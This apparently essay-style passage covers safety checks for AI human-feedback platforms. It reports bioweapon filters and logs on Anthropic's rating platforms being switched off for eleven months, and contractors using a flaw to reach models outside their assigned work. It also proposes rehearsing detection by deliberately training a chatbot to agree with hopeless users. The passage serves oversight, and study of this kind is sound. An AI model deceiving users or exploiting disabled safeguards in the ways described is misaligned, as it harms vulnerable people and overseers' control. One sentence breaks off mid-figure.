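The labelling platform also needs its own safety check, because an emergency brings in many new people at once. For eleven months, the filters that stop Claude helping with biological weapons didn't run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. The setting that turned them off also turned off the logs, and many of the vendors that vetted the 50,000 people couldn't have stopped even a moderately capable attacker from getting hired, according to The Next Web. Anthropic later had Claude search the old conversations. It flagged 1,197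 as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from planned red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In a separate case, a few contractors used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work for several weeks. A developer should decide before an emergency which filters raters may work without, and for which tasks, because in a hurry it will be tempted to switch off any that slow them down.

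The developer should then rehearse the whole process with a planted fault. A small team could train a copy of the chatbot to agree with users who feel hopeless in an unusual circumstance, then give it to colleagues who know only that something is wrong. Anthropic did something similar when it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see how badly it would behave. The rehearsal would show how long the colleagues need to find the fault, which is the step that extra clinicians shorten least.
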